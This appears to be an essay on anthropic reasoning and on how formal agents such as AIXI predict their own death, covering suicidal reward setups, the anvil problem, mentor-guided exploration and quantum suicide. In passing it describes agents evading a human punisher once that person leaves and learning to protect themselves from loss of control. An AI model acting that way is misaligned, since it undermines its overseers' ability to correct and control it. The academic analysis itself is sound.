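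By Bayes' theorem, someone who was certain of an infinite past and gave any positive prior to repeated lives should become certain that people live more than once. This resembles the version of the pill bottle case in which the woman has ruled out every other explanation of what she sees, but here the alternative, a single life, has a likelihood of zero because of an argument about infinity. Huemer's conclusion is more cautious because he allows that the past may be finite. If time began 13.8 billion years ago, a single life that included the present would be improbable but not impossible.

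The probability that your life falls in this century may not be zero. If you live exactly once, the probabilities of your living in each century must add up to 1. But if every past century is equally likely to contain your life and each has probability zero, the standard rule for infinite sums makes the total zero. Huemer could drop that rule, or say only that the probability is lower than any positive number we name. Someone who keeps the rule must treat some centuries as more likely than others, and then this century can have a positive probability.

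Many philosophers would also reject his assumption about when a person could have lived. If you could only have come from your actual parents, you could not have been born in any of those infinitely many earlier centuries. A perfect copy of you that appeared a trillion years from now might also be a different person. Huemer needs a theory on which you could have existed at very different times, such as one on which a person is an immaterial soul that can occupy different bodies.

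The word "now" causes a further difficulty. Suppose a night watchman listens at a randomly chosen moment and hears a bell. He has good evidence that the bell rings often. But if he sleeps until the bell wakes him, he will hear it when he wakes even if it rings only once in a thousand years. Huemer treats "you are alive now" like the observation in the first case, as if the present moment had been chosen at random. But you can ask whether you are alive only while you are alive, so you would find yourself alive whenever you asked, even if you lived only once.

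This differs from the excuse that Leslie rejected in the prisoner's case, though it may sound similar, because there was a real chance that the prisoner would not be alive to ask. The bell was sure to wake the second watchman at some time, and a person who is certain to live at least once is in the same position. SIA applied to moments of a person's life would still favour the theory with more of them, and so it would support Huemer. That support would grow without limit as the number of lives grew, which most people who object to the Presumptuous Philosopher would count against SIA.

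## How formal learning agents predict their own death

The conclusions a survivor should draw from surviving depend on what she thought possible beforehand. Nobody could list everything a real person thinks possible, but mathematicians can do so for an idealised agent. The best-known such agent is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. He specified its prior and learning rule exactly, so we can prove results about the probability it assigns to its own death.

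### How AIXI learns and chooses

At each step, AIXI chooses an action and then receives a percept from its environment, consisting of an observation and a numerical reward. The environment can be a game of chess or a whole physical world, as long as a computer program, perhaps with access to random numbers, could produce the percepts.

AIXI starts with some credence in every environment of this kind, weighted by Solomonoff's universal prior, which favours environments that short programs can produce. It then conditionalizes on each percept. Its expectations are an average of the predictions for each environment, weighted by its current credence in that environment. Researchers call this average the mixture, and AIXI believes something only in the sense that the mixture makes it probable. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) defines AIXI as the policy that would have the highest expected total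 reward if the mixture itself were the environment. Later rewards usually count for less in this total.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments with these weights, though another agent may do better in a particular environment. No computer could run AIXI, but programs can approximate it. A sceptical chapter, *Solomonoff induction* (2026), argues that no prior is truly universal, because every learning method relies on assumptions that help in some situations and hurt in others.

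### The missing probability

Suppose a machine prints a string of 0s and 1s, tossing two coins before each symbol. If both land heads, it prints 0, and if they differ, it prints 1. If both land tails, it loops forever and prints nothing more. The next symbol is therefore 0 with probability 1/4 and 1 with probability 1/2, and the remaining 1/4 is the probability that there is no next symbol.

Mathematicians call a rule that assigns probabilities in this way, with totals that may fall short of 1, a semimeasure. The shortfall is the semimeasure loss. For an environment ν, after a history h and an action a, it is

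L(h, a) = 1 − Σ ν(e | h, a),

where the sum runs over every possible next percept e. As *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) explains, any machine that turns random bits into a string of symbols defines a semimeasure in this way.

No algorithm can identify every program that gets stuck, for the same reason that none can determine in general whether a program will finish running. AIXI therefore has to include these programs, and its mixture has a loss of its own, which is the average of the environments' losses weighted by AIXI's credence in each.

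*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) interprets this loss as AIXI's estimate of the chance that it will die. AIXI is a function that takes a history ending in a percept and returns an action. If the next percept never comes, the function has no input, and the agent never acts again. This notion of death doesn't distinguish dying from falling into an endless dreamless sleep, but it is very general, because any pattern of risks over time matches the losses of some semimeasure.

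No evidence can make AIXI certain that an action will or won't kill it. Whatever the action, AIXI gives some credence to environments that might stop producing percepts at the next step, and some to environments that might produce another. Its estimate of the chance of death is therefore always above 0 and below 1, so it satisfies regularity on this question.

### Why the reward range matters

Death can also be modelled as a state that the agent never leaves and in which it always gets the same percept, whatever it does. Martin and colleagues prove that for an agent that maximises expected reward, semimeasure loss is equivalent to entering such a state if the reward there is zero.

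To see why, suppose we add a new percept, "dead", to any environment with a loss. It gets the missing probability and a reward of 0, and it repeats forever once it has appeared. The probabilities now add up to 1, and every policy has the same value as before. For example, if an action has a 0.7 chance of bringing a reward of 10 and a 0.3 chance of bringing nothing ever again, its value is 0.7 × 10 = 7. With the new percept, its value is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0, which is still 7. So an agent can take account of its death without any explicit idea of death, but it will value death at exactly zero.

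As a result, subtracting the same amount from every reward can make an agent choose to die. Suppose an agent already knows how its environment works. One action brings a reward of 0.6 at every step, and another kills it at once. On average per step, living is worth 0.6 and dying is worth 0, so the agent lives. Subtracting 1 from every reward makes living worth −0.4 but leaves dying at 0, so the agent kills itself.

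The paper proves both results in general. If rewards are never negative, an agent that knows its environment avoids any action that means certain immediate death, provided some other action is worth more than zero. If all rewards are negative, the agent takes a certainly fatal action whenever one is available. Subtracting the same amount from every reward normally doesn't change an agent's choices, because it lowers the value of every option equally. Here it does, because death is not on the list of rewards and its value stays at zero. A designer could prevent the reversal by adding the "dead" percept explicitly and lowering its reward to −1 along with the others.

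The subtraction changes only the agent's preference, leaving its beliefs, including the probability it gives to dying, the same. If the agent avoided an action, we therefore could not infer how likely it thought the action was to kill it. Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safety device to make an agent destroy itself once it became capable enough to be dangerous. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent would also be a hazard.

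### Confidence that grows with survival

AIXI does not know its environment, so it has to estimate the danger. Every risky environment has a safe counterpart that produces the same percepts in the same proportions, but with their probabilities rescaled at each step to add up to 1. The safe counterpart of the coin-tossing machine prints 0 with probability 1/3 and 1 with probability 2/3, and never gets stuck. Either symbol is 3/4 as likely on the risky version as on the safe one, so each symbol AIXI sees multiplies the odds that the machine is the risky version by 3/4.

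Suppose a learner considers only these two versions and starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 in favor of the risky one. After 24 symbols, the odds are about even. After 50, the learner's credence in the risky version is about 1 in 1,800, and it puts the chance of silence at the next step at about 1 in 7,000. If the machine is the risky one, the true chance is still 1 in 4.

The surviving revolver player reasons this way as she grows more confident that her gun is empty. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI generally does the same. The odds it assigns to the true, risky environment over its safe counterpart never rise, and they fall each time it survives a real risk, so it becomes more confident that it was never in danger.

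"Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence" also proves that AIXI's estimate of the chance of death, given the actions it actually takes, tends to zero. The proof adds up the expected squared differences between AIXI's predictions and those of the safe counterpart over all time. This total is at most ln 2 times the length in bits of the shortest program for the safe counterpart. If that program is 100 bits long, the total is at most about 69. Because the total is finite, the expected squared differences must shrink to zero. The bound depends on Solomonoff's prior, so the result does not extend to every agent that averages over environments.

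The paper stresses that the estimate falls whatever the true risk. This is true for an agent that keeps surviving, but few do. With a risk of 1 in 4 at each step, more than half die within three steps, while their credence that the environment is dangerous is still above 0.99. Only about one in 1.8 million lasts 50 steps, and none lasts forever. If an environment gives an agent some chance of surviving forever, its risks must shrink to zero, so an agent that did survive forever there would end up with roughly the right estimate. The estimate is therefore badly wrong only for the rare agents that have survived a long run of serious risks.

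### A cliff that AIXI never jumps off

AIXI can become almost sure that it will live without becoming sure that nothing could kill it. Martin and colleagues illustrate this with an environment where the agent can choose at every step between a safe action that always brings the same percept and jumping off a cliff, which is always fatal.

Suppose AIXI stays away from the edge. At each step, the hypothesis that the jump is fatal and the hypothesis that it is harmless predict the same percept. The likelihood ratio is 1, so if AIXI initially considered the fatal hypothesis nine times as likely as the harmless one, it still does after a million steps. By then it is nearly certain that it will survive the next step, because it knows it will take the safe action. But it still assigns a high probability to dying if it jumps.

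The agent's own survival can mislead it only about dangers it has already faced. It would have to jump and survive before its survival could make it confident that jumping was harmless. Until then, its belief about the cliff rests entirely on its prior and on indirect evidence, such as how other things behave when they fall. If its prior made the jump look harmless and rewarding, the agent would jump.

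### The anvil objection

Critics doubt that AIXI would form the right belief about the cliff at all. In *The Problem with AIXI*, Bensinger (2014) gives the example of AIXI dropping an anvil on its own head, and attributes his arguments largely to Yudkowsky. AIXI's hypotheses are programs that take in its actions and send back percepts. Its memory and calculations are not part of any of these programs, just as a person playing a video game is not in the game. They could not be, because no program can compute exactly what AIXI does. AIXI therefore has no hypothesis in which it is a physical object that an anvil could destroy.

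People learn about death partly by seeing others die and recognising that they themselves are the same kind of creature. AIXI could learn that anvils crush machines, but it would have no reason to count itself as one. One reader of the essay adds that even if AIXI watched its exact twin being destroyed, its own percepts would continue as before.

Bensinger's essay is a dialogue in which an imaginary defender of AIXI suggests repairs. She proposes a scanner that reports the state of AIXI's circuits. Bensinger replies that AIXI would learn to predict the scanner's readings, but would still assume that its later actions will follow from a complete memory of the past, even though damage to the circuits could erase that memory. She also proposes punishing AIXI a little more for every step it takes towards a cliff. He answers that AIXI might suspect a great reward lies at the bottom. It might also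 notice that the punishments come from a person with a button, and go over the cliff once that person has left.

Her best suggestion is to include programs that halt. Bensinger thinks AIXI would give them too little weight. If AIXI's percepts have never stopped, for any program that reproduces its history and then halts, there should be a shorter program that reproduces the same history and continues. If halting takes 20 extra bits, the program that halts gets about a millionth as much weight as the one that continues.

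The 2016 paper shows that AIXI can at least represent its percepts ending. Cole Wyeth makes the same point in a later comment on the essay, noting that some programs run forever but stop producing output, even without an instruction to halt. He sees no reason why such a program could not sometimes be the most plausible hypothesis.

Bensinger's argument about length is harder to answer, but it rests on the assumption that a program always needs extra instructions to stop producing output. Suppose a program simulates a camera and passes on whatever signal comes through the camera's cable. When a simulated anvil crushes the camera, the program might wait forever for the next signal, without any added instruction. A slightly different program would go on reporting a black picture, or nonsense. AIXI's expectations about the anvil depend on which program is shortest, and that is hard to say.

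### Learning from smaller injuries

Several researchers who work on AIXI think that the objection exaggerates the difference between death and other events. An anonymous specialist replied that receiving no more observations is not really different from receiving the observation "nothing" forever with a fixed reward. The theorem about the permanent state of zero reward later made this precise. The specialist also pointed out that no learner knows what an anvil does before it has some experience with heavy objects, and that most damage is just another fact about the environment. For example, if an injury after step 718 makes AIXI's right arm move whenever it tries to move the left, a program can describe that, so AIXI can learn it.

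Wyeth reports that Hutter does not expect the problem to matter in practice. In Hutter's view, AIXI would build a model of its own body by watching itself act, as a person sees her hand and the words it writes. Another commenter imagines AIXI running on several machines in different places. Each time someone destroyed a machine, AIXI would find that it could no longer see or do anything there, and it could learn to protect the rest.

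These replies make it plausible that AIXI would learn to value its body. Bensinger answers that the remaining errors would come from its prior rather than from a lack of evidence. Like AIXI, a child needs protection from cliffs, but she can eventually understand that her thoughts depend on her brain, an idea AIXI cannot represent.

A more recent proposal changes how AIXI treats its own past actions. Suppose engineers interfere harmlessly with its circuits, so that it raises its right arm when its calculations called for the left. Standard AIXI takes its record of past actions as given, so it treats the movement as a poor choice and learns nothing about its circuits. The revised agent ignores that record. It works out from its percepts what it would have chosen at each earlier step, and compares this with what its camera shows its body doing. It can then learn that interfering with a certain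 box stops its body from carrying out its choices. From this it can infer that crushing the box would probably make that loss of control permanent, with no further reward.

A theorem supports part of this argument. If some computable process alters the agent's actions, the revised agent receives each possible series of percepts with the same probability as an ordinary AIXI whose environment included that process from the beginning. So it deals with interference as well as AIXI deals with any other feature of its environment. The step from interference to the anvil is informal, and it depends on engineers injuring the agent mildly before it can injure itself badly. The agent still cannot literally believe that its choices depend on its circuits.

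### Agents that predict their own actions

The most direct way to include AIXI in its own model of the world is to have it predict its actions as well as its percepts, as though one process produced both. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) calls this version joint AIXI. Researchers had generally assumed that it would fail, but nobody seems to have analysed it in detail.

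In one of the simplest possible environments, each percept copies the action just taken. If the agent outputs 1 it sees 1, and if it outputs 0 it sees 0. For some endless sequences of actions, joint AIXI's predictions provably never settle on this rule. However much it has seen, it will at some later steps give the correct percept a probability clearly below 1, so the probability it gives to the whole series of percepts falls to zero. Ordinary AIXI cannot fail like this. If it gives the copying environment an initial weight of one in a thousand, the probability it gives to the whole series can never fall below one in a thousand.

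The proof is limited because it assumes that an adversary chooses the actions and that they follow no computable pattern. Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether joint AIXI would ever choose such actions itself, so it may still learn well in reasonable environments. They also show that rescaling its predictions at each step, so that they add up to 1, lets it learn any deterministic environment even if an adversary picks the actions. Whether this also works in environments that involve chance is an open question. But if the missing probability is the agent's estimate of its own death, rescaling eliminates that estimate, and the agent then predicts that another percept will always come.

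Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, instead give an agent hypotheses about whole universes that include the agent. A theoretical device called a reflective oracle allows these hypotheses to describe agents as powerful as the one considering them. This answers the complaint that the agent cannot conceive of itself as part of the world. But they mainly study how such agents predict one another and cooperate, and an agent that can represent itself in a universe might still be wrong about what an anvil would do to it.

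### Silence as ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, think we can treat a program that stops producing output as having stopped making predictions, not as predicting the agent's death, just as a forecaster who resigns is not predicting the end of weather. They say they know of no strong argument that semimeasure loss, the probability left unassigned when programs stop producing output, tends to match a real chance of death.

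Their alternative reading treats the missing probability as total ignorance about what comes next. The coin-tossing machine gave 1/4 to the symbol 0 and 1/2 to the symbol 1. The missing 1/4 can be divided between them in any way, so the probability of 0 can be anything from 1/4 to 1/2, and 1 gets the rest. The agent then has a set of probability distributions instead of one. To choose between policies, it can use the Choquet integral, which here amounts to valuing each policy under the distribution in the set that is worst for that policy.

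If the lowest possible reward is 0, the worst that can follow a silence is an endless run of zeros. The pessimistic agent then values every policy as it would if silence were death, so we cannot tell from its behaviour which reading is right. The two readings give policies different values when the lowest reward is not 0, as in an environment that Wyeth and Hutter call perilous.

In the perilous environment, the agent chooses action 1 or action 2 at each step, and the reward equals the number of the action. Action 1 is safe, but action 2 has a 1/2 chance of ending everything before the reward arrives. A reward at step t counts for 1/2^t of its face value. An agent that always takes action 1 gets

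1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1.

An agent that always takes action 2 has a 1/2^t chance of receiving the reward at step t. If silence is death, its policy is worth

2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3.

The agent should therefore play safe. Now suppose silence means only that the agent doesn't know what comes next. The only possible rewards are 1 and 2, so the worst that can follow a silence is a reward of 1 at every later step. The risky policy yields at least 1 at each step, plus an extra 1 for as long as the predictions continue. Its value is 1 + 1/3 = 4/3, and the pessimistic agent prefers it. If we instead rescale the probabilities, silence never occurs and the risky policy is worth 2.

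| Treatment of the missing probability | Risky policy | Safe policy | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent dies | 2/3 | 1 | Safe |
| Ignorance, assuming the worst possible rewards | 4/3 | 1 | Risky |
| Rescaling, so that nothing is missing | 2 | 1 | Risky |

The ignorance reading would avoid the behaviour of the suicidal agents of 2016. When every reward is negative, a pessimistic agent would assume that silence is followed by the lowest reward forever, so it would avoid silence rather than seek it. Subtracting the same amount from every reward would no longer change its choices. The ignorance reading also allows programs to approximate the values of policies from below in some cases where the death reading does not.

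But if the perilous environment does kill the agent, an agent that expects 4/3 will receive only 2/3 on average. Some programs in AIXI's mixture stop producing output because they correctly describe a world in which the agent's percepts end, and others stop because they have got stuck. The semimeasure loss adds the two together, so it can't be read entirely as death or entirely as ignorance. Wyeth and Hutter describe their analysis as exploratory and grant that not knowing what comes next is not in itself a reason to assume the worst.

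### Agents that people could build

Martin and colleagues warn that it would be naive to expect every agent to behave like AIXI, because nobody can build AIXI and computable agents may differ from it in ways that the analysis misses. For example, the theorem about growing confidence requires the agent's hypotheses to include the safe counterpart of the true environment. AIXI has that hypothesis because it has every computable one, but a program that people could run might lack it.

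If a small learning program's only hypothesis is the risky version of the coin-tossing machine, its estimate of the chance of silence will stay at 1/4 however long it survives, because it has no safer hypothesis to favor instead. A program whose hypotheses include only machines that never get stuck starts with an estimate of 0, which conditionalization can never raise. AIXI is never certain that it will survive, but this second program is, solely because its designer left out the machines that can get stuck.

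Designers also decide whether shutting down counts as a percept with its own reward, so they can avoid the reversal that makes AIXI-like agents suicidal. Meulemans and colleagues suggest that their self-predicting agents are a useful model for current AI systems that learn to predict actions and percepts together. But the proof that AIXI's estimated probability of death tends to zero depends on a Solomonoff prior over all programs, and these systems do not start from that prior. Researchers would have to test such a system to find out what it predicts will follow its own shutdown and whether that prediction affects its behavior.

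## Acting when the hypothesis cannot be ruled out

People who cannot be certain whether their faculties have failed still have to act, often before they can check. The usual rule is to choose the option with the highest expected value, which is the average value of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. This rule requires only credences, or degrees of belief, so an agent can follow it without being certain of anything.

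### Choosing as if one's faculties work

Suppose a woman seems to see smoke coming under her bedroom door, but has credence 0.9 that she is a Boltzmann brain. If she is one, she will be gone in a moment and her decisions will have no effect. If she is not, getting out of the building may save her life. In the table, her escape has a value of 100 and every other outcome has a value of 0.

| Choice | If her faculties are broken (credence 0.9) | If they work (credence 0.1) | Expected value |
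|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the building | 0 | 100 | 10 |
| Stay in bed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

She should leave, although she thinks there is probably no smoke. If q is her credence that her faculties are broken, leaving is better than staying by 100 × (1 − q), so she should leave whenever q is below 1, even if it is 0.999999. If she were certain that her faculties were broken, the two choices would be equally good and she would have no reason to leave.

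In the 1930s the philosopher Hans Reichenbach used a similar argument to defend induction, the practice of expecting observed regularities to continue. He accepted that nobody can prove that nature is regular. But he argued that if nature is regular, induction will eventually find the regularities, and if it isn't, no method of prediction will succeed. He compared this to a doctor who doesn't know whether an operation will save a patient but knows that nothing else could. Critics replied that infinitely many other methods would also eventually find the regularities, so the argument doesn't favour induction over them. The woman who sees smoke avoids this difficulty because she is comparing only two actions.

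Her argument works only if her choice makes no difference when her faculties are broken. If it makes any difference then, she has to consider how likely that case is. Suppose that if she is a Boltzmann brain, she can spend her last moment on a pleasant daydream, worth 1, but only by staying in bed. With credence 0.9 that she is such a brain, staying is worth 0.9 and leaving is still worth 10. With credence 0.999, staying is worth about 1 and leaving only 0.1, so she should stay.

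For a driver who may have taken a drug, most of what is at stake is in the broken case. A man on his way home from a party hears that somebody may have put a drug in the drinks, one that slows people's reactions but leaves them feeling alert. Driving on is worth 10 to him if he is sober, because he gets home on time, and −1,000 if he is drugged. Stopping is worth 0 either way. If his credence that he is drugged is 0.9, the expected value of driving on is

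0.9 × (−1,000) + 0.1 × 10 = −899.

He should stop. With these values, he should do so whenever his credence that he is drugged is above about one per cent. If he chose as if his reactions were normal, he would drive on.

Suppose stopping is better than driving by D if he is drugged, and driving is better than stopping by S if he is sober. If q is the probability that he is drugged, he should stop when q × D is greater than (1 − q) × S. In the smoke case, D is zero. Stopping a car takes less skill than driving it home, so he can act on his suspicion without relying much on the reactions he doubts. If even stopping were difficult, he would have done better to give someone else his keys before the party.

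The pragmatic argument gives the woman a reason to leave the building but not to lower her credence that she is a Boltzmann brain, because payoffs do not appear in Bayes' theorem. If escaping were worth 1,000 to her instead of 100, she would have more reason to leave but no more evidence that the smoke was real.

Acting as if something is true can lead to different choices from believing it. Suppose someone in a building sees smoke but suspects that she has taken a drug that makes people hallucinate it, and a blood test tomorrow will show whether she has. Even if her credence that she took the drug is 0.9, she should leave the building, because going outside is easy and there might be a real fire. But she should also accept a bet at even odds that the test will be positive, which she would refuse if she believed that her eyes were working.

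The same distinction applies to Carroll's proposal to give cosmologies full of Boltzmann brains a prior of nearly zero. If the reason is that science would otherwise be pointless, that is a reason to keep doing science, but it doesn't show how probable those cosmologies are.

### Allowing for a mistake in the argument

The driver could try to work out how likely he is to crash, but he might get the calculation wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this matters most when the calculated risk is very small and the possible harm very large. When an expert calculates the probability of a catastrophe, the result is really the probability of the catastrophe given that the expert's argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound. Then

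P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not-A) × P(not-A).

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so we put the chance that it is flawed at one in a thousand, and we think that even if it is flawed, the risk of catastrophe is only one in a thousand. Then

P(X) = 10^-9 × 0.999 + 10^-3 × 10^-3 ≈ 10^-6.

The risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the one in a billion that the report claimed. If the catastrophe happened, there would be about a 99.9 per cent chance that the report's argument was flawed. Even if the report calls the catastrophe impossible, the risk can still be greater than zero, because the report's figure applies only if its argument is sound.

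More than one in a thousand scientific papers probably have serious flaws. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one paper in a thousand and one in a hundred if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Ord and colleagues divide the possible mistakes into those in the background theory, the model of the particular situation, and the calculation. A paper's argument is sound only if all three are good enough. If the theory has a 0.99 chance of being adequate, the model has a 0.99 chance given that the theory is, and the calculation has a 0.999 chance of being correct, the argument has about a 0.98 chance of being sound.

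Simple mistakes are common even when people try hard to avoid them. Hospital staff get about 1 to 2 per cent of drug doses wrong. In 1999 NASA lost a spacecraft at Mars because one piece of software produced figures in imperial units and another treated them as metric.

If the calculated risk is moderate, a flaw in the report might just as well mean that the true risk is lower as that it is higher. But if the calculated risk is one in a billion, almost any other figure would be higher. No amount of checking can remove the possibility of error, but Ord and colleagues argue that a second, independent argument can reduce it. If each of the two arguments has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are is one in a million. With the figures above, the total risk then falls to about two in a billion.

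This depends on the arguments being independent, and a possibly hypoxic pilot's second fuel calculation is not independent of her first. Suppose she calculates a one in a million chance of running out of fuel, but there is an even chance that she has misjudged the readings and, if she has, an even chance that she will run out. Her real risk is then about one in four. A co-pilot wearing an oxygen mask could reduce that risk much more by checking the calculation than she could by checking it herself. Ord and colleagues also note that no argument can fully allow for the possibility that it is flawed, because that would require another argument.

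The hardest number to estimate is the risk if the argument is flawed. If someone makes a mistake while proving that a new toaster will not destroy the Earth, we should return to the risk we assigned before we saw the proof, which was lower than one in a thousand. The formula therefore doesn't justify every absurd fear.

The possibility of a mistake in the reasoning makes some reassuring figures meaningless. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, speaking at an Oxford conference, put the chance of a black hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider below 10^-40. If the reasoning behind this figure has a one in a billion chance of being wrong, and disaster would then have a one in a billion chance of happening, the risk is about 10^-18, almost all of it from the possibility of a mistake. That is still tiny, but it is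 at least 10^22 times the quoted figure.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends the principle that the greater a possible disaster, the less probable it has to be before we should take it seriously. It considers the objection, known as Pascal's mugging, that this principle would forbid almost anything, because someone can always claim that an action might have sufficiently terrible results. It replies that the danger it discusses, from artificial intelligence, is far from improbable. That reply doesn't help with risks whose probability is 10^-18. A better answer for those is that refusing to act also has remote chances of disaster, so one has to compare the risks of acting with the risks of not acting.

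### Learning about a fatal danger without meeting it

The agent can best reduce such uncertainty by getting more evidence, but if the danger is fatal, she has to get it without trying the dangerous thing herself, for example by looking at what happened to others. If 998 people like her have taken a medicine and none of them died, Laplace's rule puts the chance that it would kill the next person at about one in a thousand. She has to count everyone who took it, though. If she asks a club of mushroom pickers whether a species is safe to eat, her sample will leave out any members who died from eating it.

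She can also learn from smaller harms. A doctor who suspects a dangerous allergy can prick the patient's skin with a trace of the substance and see whether a lump appears. This works only if the small harm predicts the large one. For example, a bridge that shows no strain under a car may still collapse under a lorry.

When she has no victims or smaller versions of the danger to study, she has to rely on theory. An engineer can calculate the load at which a new kind of bridge would fail before anyone drives over it. Theory can also show that the experiment has, in effect, already happened elsewhere. Physicists defended the Large Hadron Collider partly on the grounds that cosmic rays have been striking planets and stars at higher energies for billions of years without destroying them. But any such argument could be mistaken, so its conclusion needs the correction that Ord and colleagues describe.

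### An agent that has to try everything

A learner who relies on these methods may never find out whether something that looks fatal would have been wonderful. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) describe how one of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he could not settle the question and might be missing out on a great deal.

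They prove that an agent that insists on settling every such question is doomed. Much research on learning agents avoids this problem by assuming that an agent can get from any situation to any other, and so can recover from every mistake. Their theorem does not assume this. It concerns agents like AIXI, with rewards between 0 and 1. The value of a policy is the expected average of future rewards, with later rewards counting for less. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, the value of its policy approaches that of the best policy available from its current situation. This requirement is weak, since an agent that has fallen into a pit meets it by doing as well as possible there.

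The theorem also relies on the paper's No Heaven Assumption, which is that no course of action in the agent's actual environment leads to nearly maximal rewards forever. Under the theorem's assumptions, for any event, with probability 1, either the event happens or the agent permanently loses the ability to bring it about. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or, in the paper's term, incapacitated.

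The proof runs roughly as follows.

1. Suppose the agent tries some computable course of action, such as jumping off a roof, only a certain number of times and then never again, although it keeps getting the chance.
2. There is a computable environment that matches everything the agent ever observes, but in which one more jump would have brought maximal rewards forever.
3. In that environment, the agent keeps falling short of the best available policy, because its actual rewards stay well below the maximum.
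4. So the agent is not asymptotically optimal. An agent that is must try every such course of action infinitely often, in every recognisable situation that keeps recurring.
5. If one of them has at least some fixed chance ε of destroying the agent each time, its chance of surviving m attempts is at most (1 − ε)^m, which shrinks to zero. With ε at one per cent, its chance of surviving 1,000 attempts is about 1 in 23,000.

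A slightly weaker result holds for agents that are optimal only on average over time. The three best-known agents with such guarantees have the same outcome even if the No Heaven Assumption is false.

"Incapacitated" is a strong word for the other possibility. Cohen and colleagues choose it because a capable agent in the real world, such as a person or an autopilot, could normally destroy itself, and would have to lose much of its power before it no longer could. But an agent might also lose every recognisable opportunity to destroy itself just by making its surroundings safer, and few people would call that a disaster.

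The theorem does not apply to AIXI because AIXI is not asymptotically optimal and may decide that further exploration isn't worth the risk. Cohen and colleagues give an example with two actions. One always brings a reward of 1/2. The other brings nothing until some unknown time, after which it always brings 1, but there is an even chance that this time never comes. At the start, trying the uncertain action once is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, its credence that the action will never bring a reward rises to 102/103. Another attempt is then worth at most about 0.46, so the agent keeps taking the safe reward and may never get the better one.

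It seems sensible for the agent to leave the second action untested. The agent is not certain that the action is useless, and it does not need to be. Likewise, a person can assign a small probability to being able to fly by jumping off a roof and never test it. The theorem shows that a guarantee of eventual success in every conceivable environment is not worth having, but it does not rule out an agent that explores more carefully.

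Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor, perhaps a human. Mentee starts with credences about its environment and the mentor's behavior. At each step it either takes the action it judges best or lets the mentor choose, and it is more likely to let the mentor choose when it expects to learn more from the mentor's actions. Cohen and colleagues prove that in the long run Mentee performs at least as well as the mentor and almost never needs to defer. In a simple simulated environment with traps, Mentee did better than both a weak mentor and the asymptotically optimal agents.

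The guarantee depends on the mentor, whom we must trust not to explore recklessly. Even with the guarantee, Mentee may miss opportunities that the mentor never tries. Alternatively, the agent could explore for itself while a person vetoes dangerous actions. Cohen and colleagues think this is better if the person can always recognise the danger, but they expect that in complicated environments some fatal sequences of actions will look harmless to a mentor who would never have thought of taking them. Other researchers have tried training agents in simulations, or limiting them to actions from which they can probably return.

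### Quantum suicide

Some people have argued that an agent could safely test a fatal danger on herself, because she would never experience the result that kills her. The argument comes from quantum mechanics, which uses a formula called the Born rule to give the probabilities of a measurement's outcomes. Many accounts of the theory say that only one outcome occurs, but on the many-worlds interpretation, which Hugh Everett proposed in 1957, every possible outcome occurs, each in a different branch of reality. The Born rule then gives each branch a weight. Someone who makes a measurement therefore has several successors, who all remember being her.

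Tegmark (1997), in *The Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics*, imagines a gun that measures a particle each time someone pulls the trigger. It fires on one result and clicks on the other, with equal probability. An experimenter standing out of the line of fire hears a random mixture of shots and clicks. Suppose she then stands in front of the gun for ten pulls, and any shot would kill her before she could notice it. If only one outcome of each measurement occurs, her chance of surviving is 1/1,024. If every outcome occurs, there is certain to be one branch in which she survives, having heard ten clicks, and she is dead in all the others.

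Tegmark concludes that if many-worlds is true, the experimenter is certain to hear ten clicks, and can then reject single-outcome theories at a confidence level of 99.9 per cent. But she could never convince anyone else, because her assistant sees her die in almost all the branches, by weight. This thought experiment is known as quantum suicide. Quantum immortality is the further claim that she should expect to survive every danger, since there will always be some branch in which she does. Mallah (2009), in *Many-Worlds Interpretations Can Not Imply 'Quantum Immortality'*, says that Everett privately believed this, but calls the inference a fallacy that comes from misunderstanding how probability works in the theory.

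The philosopher David Lewis argued in a 2001 lecture that if many-worlds is true, nobody should expect to be dead, because being dead is not an experience. *Expecting Immortality* (2007) recounts his suggestion that someone willing to take risks for the truth could wander about on a busy road, and would have excellent evidence for the theory if she found herself alive. But he also warned, in a passage quoted in *Many worlds*, that we should mainly expect "cumulative deterioration that stops just short of death", because there are many more ways to survive an accident badly injured than unharmed. So even on Lewis's view, the gamble is terrible unless the only possible outcomes are instant death and escaping unharmed. Lenart (2019), in *Why We Shouldn't Pity Schrödinger's Kitty*, replies that on one account of what makes a person the same across branches, almost nobody need fear this endless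 decline.

Lewis's premise is less secure than it looks, because a person can expect to have no further experiences even though there is no experience of being dead. *Expecting Immortality* describes someone who splits into two people like an amoeba, after which somebody shoots one of them. If that one sees the bullet coming, the person who is about to split should partly expect to see a bullet and then experience nothing more. If the bullet is too fast to see, there seems to be no reason for her to stop partly expecting her experiences to end.

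### Whether to get in the box

The philosopher Peter Lewis imagined that someone invites you to spend an hour in a sealed box with a cat, where there is a 50 per cent chance that a radioactive atom will decay and release a poison that kills you both. If you refuse, you risk a punishment that is unpleasant but not fatal. As an objection to the many-worlds theory, Lewis argued that it implies you should get in, since your only future self will come out unharmed.

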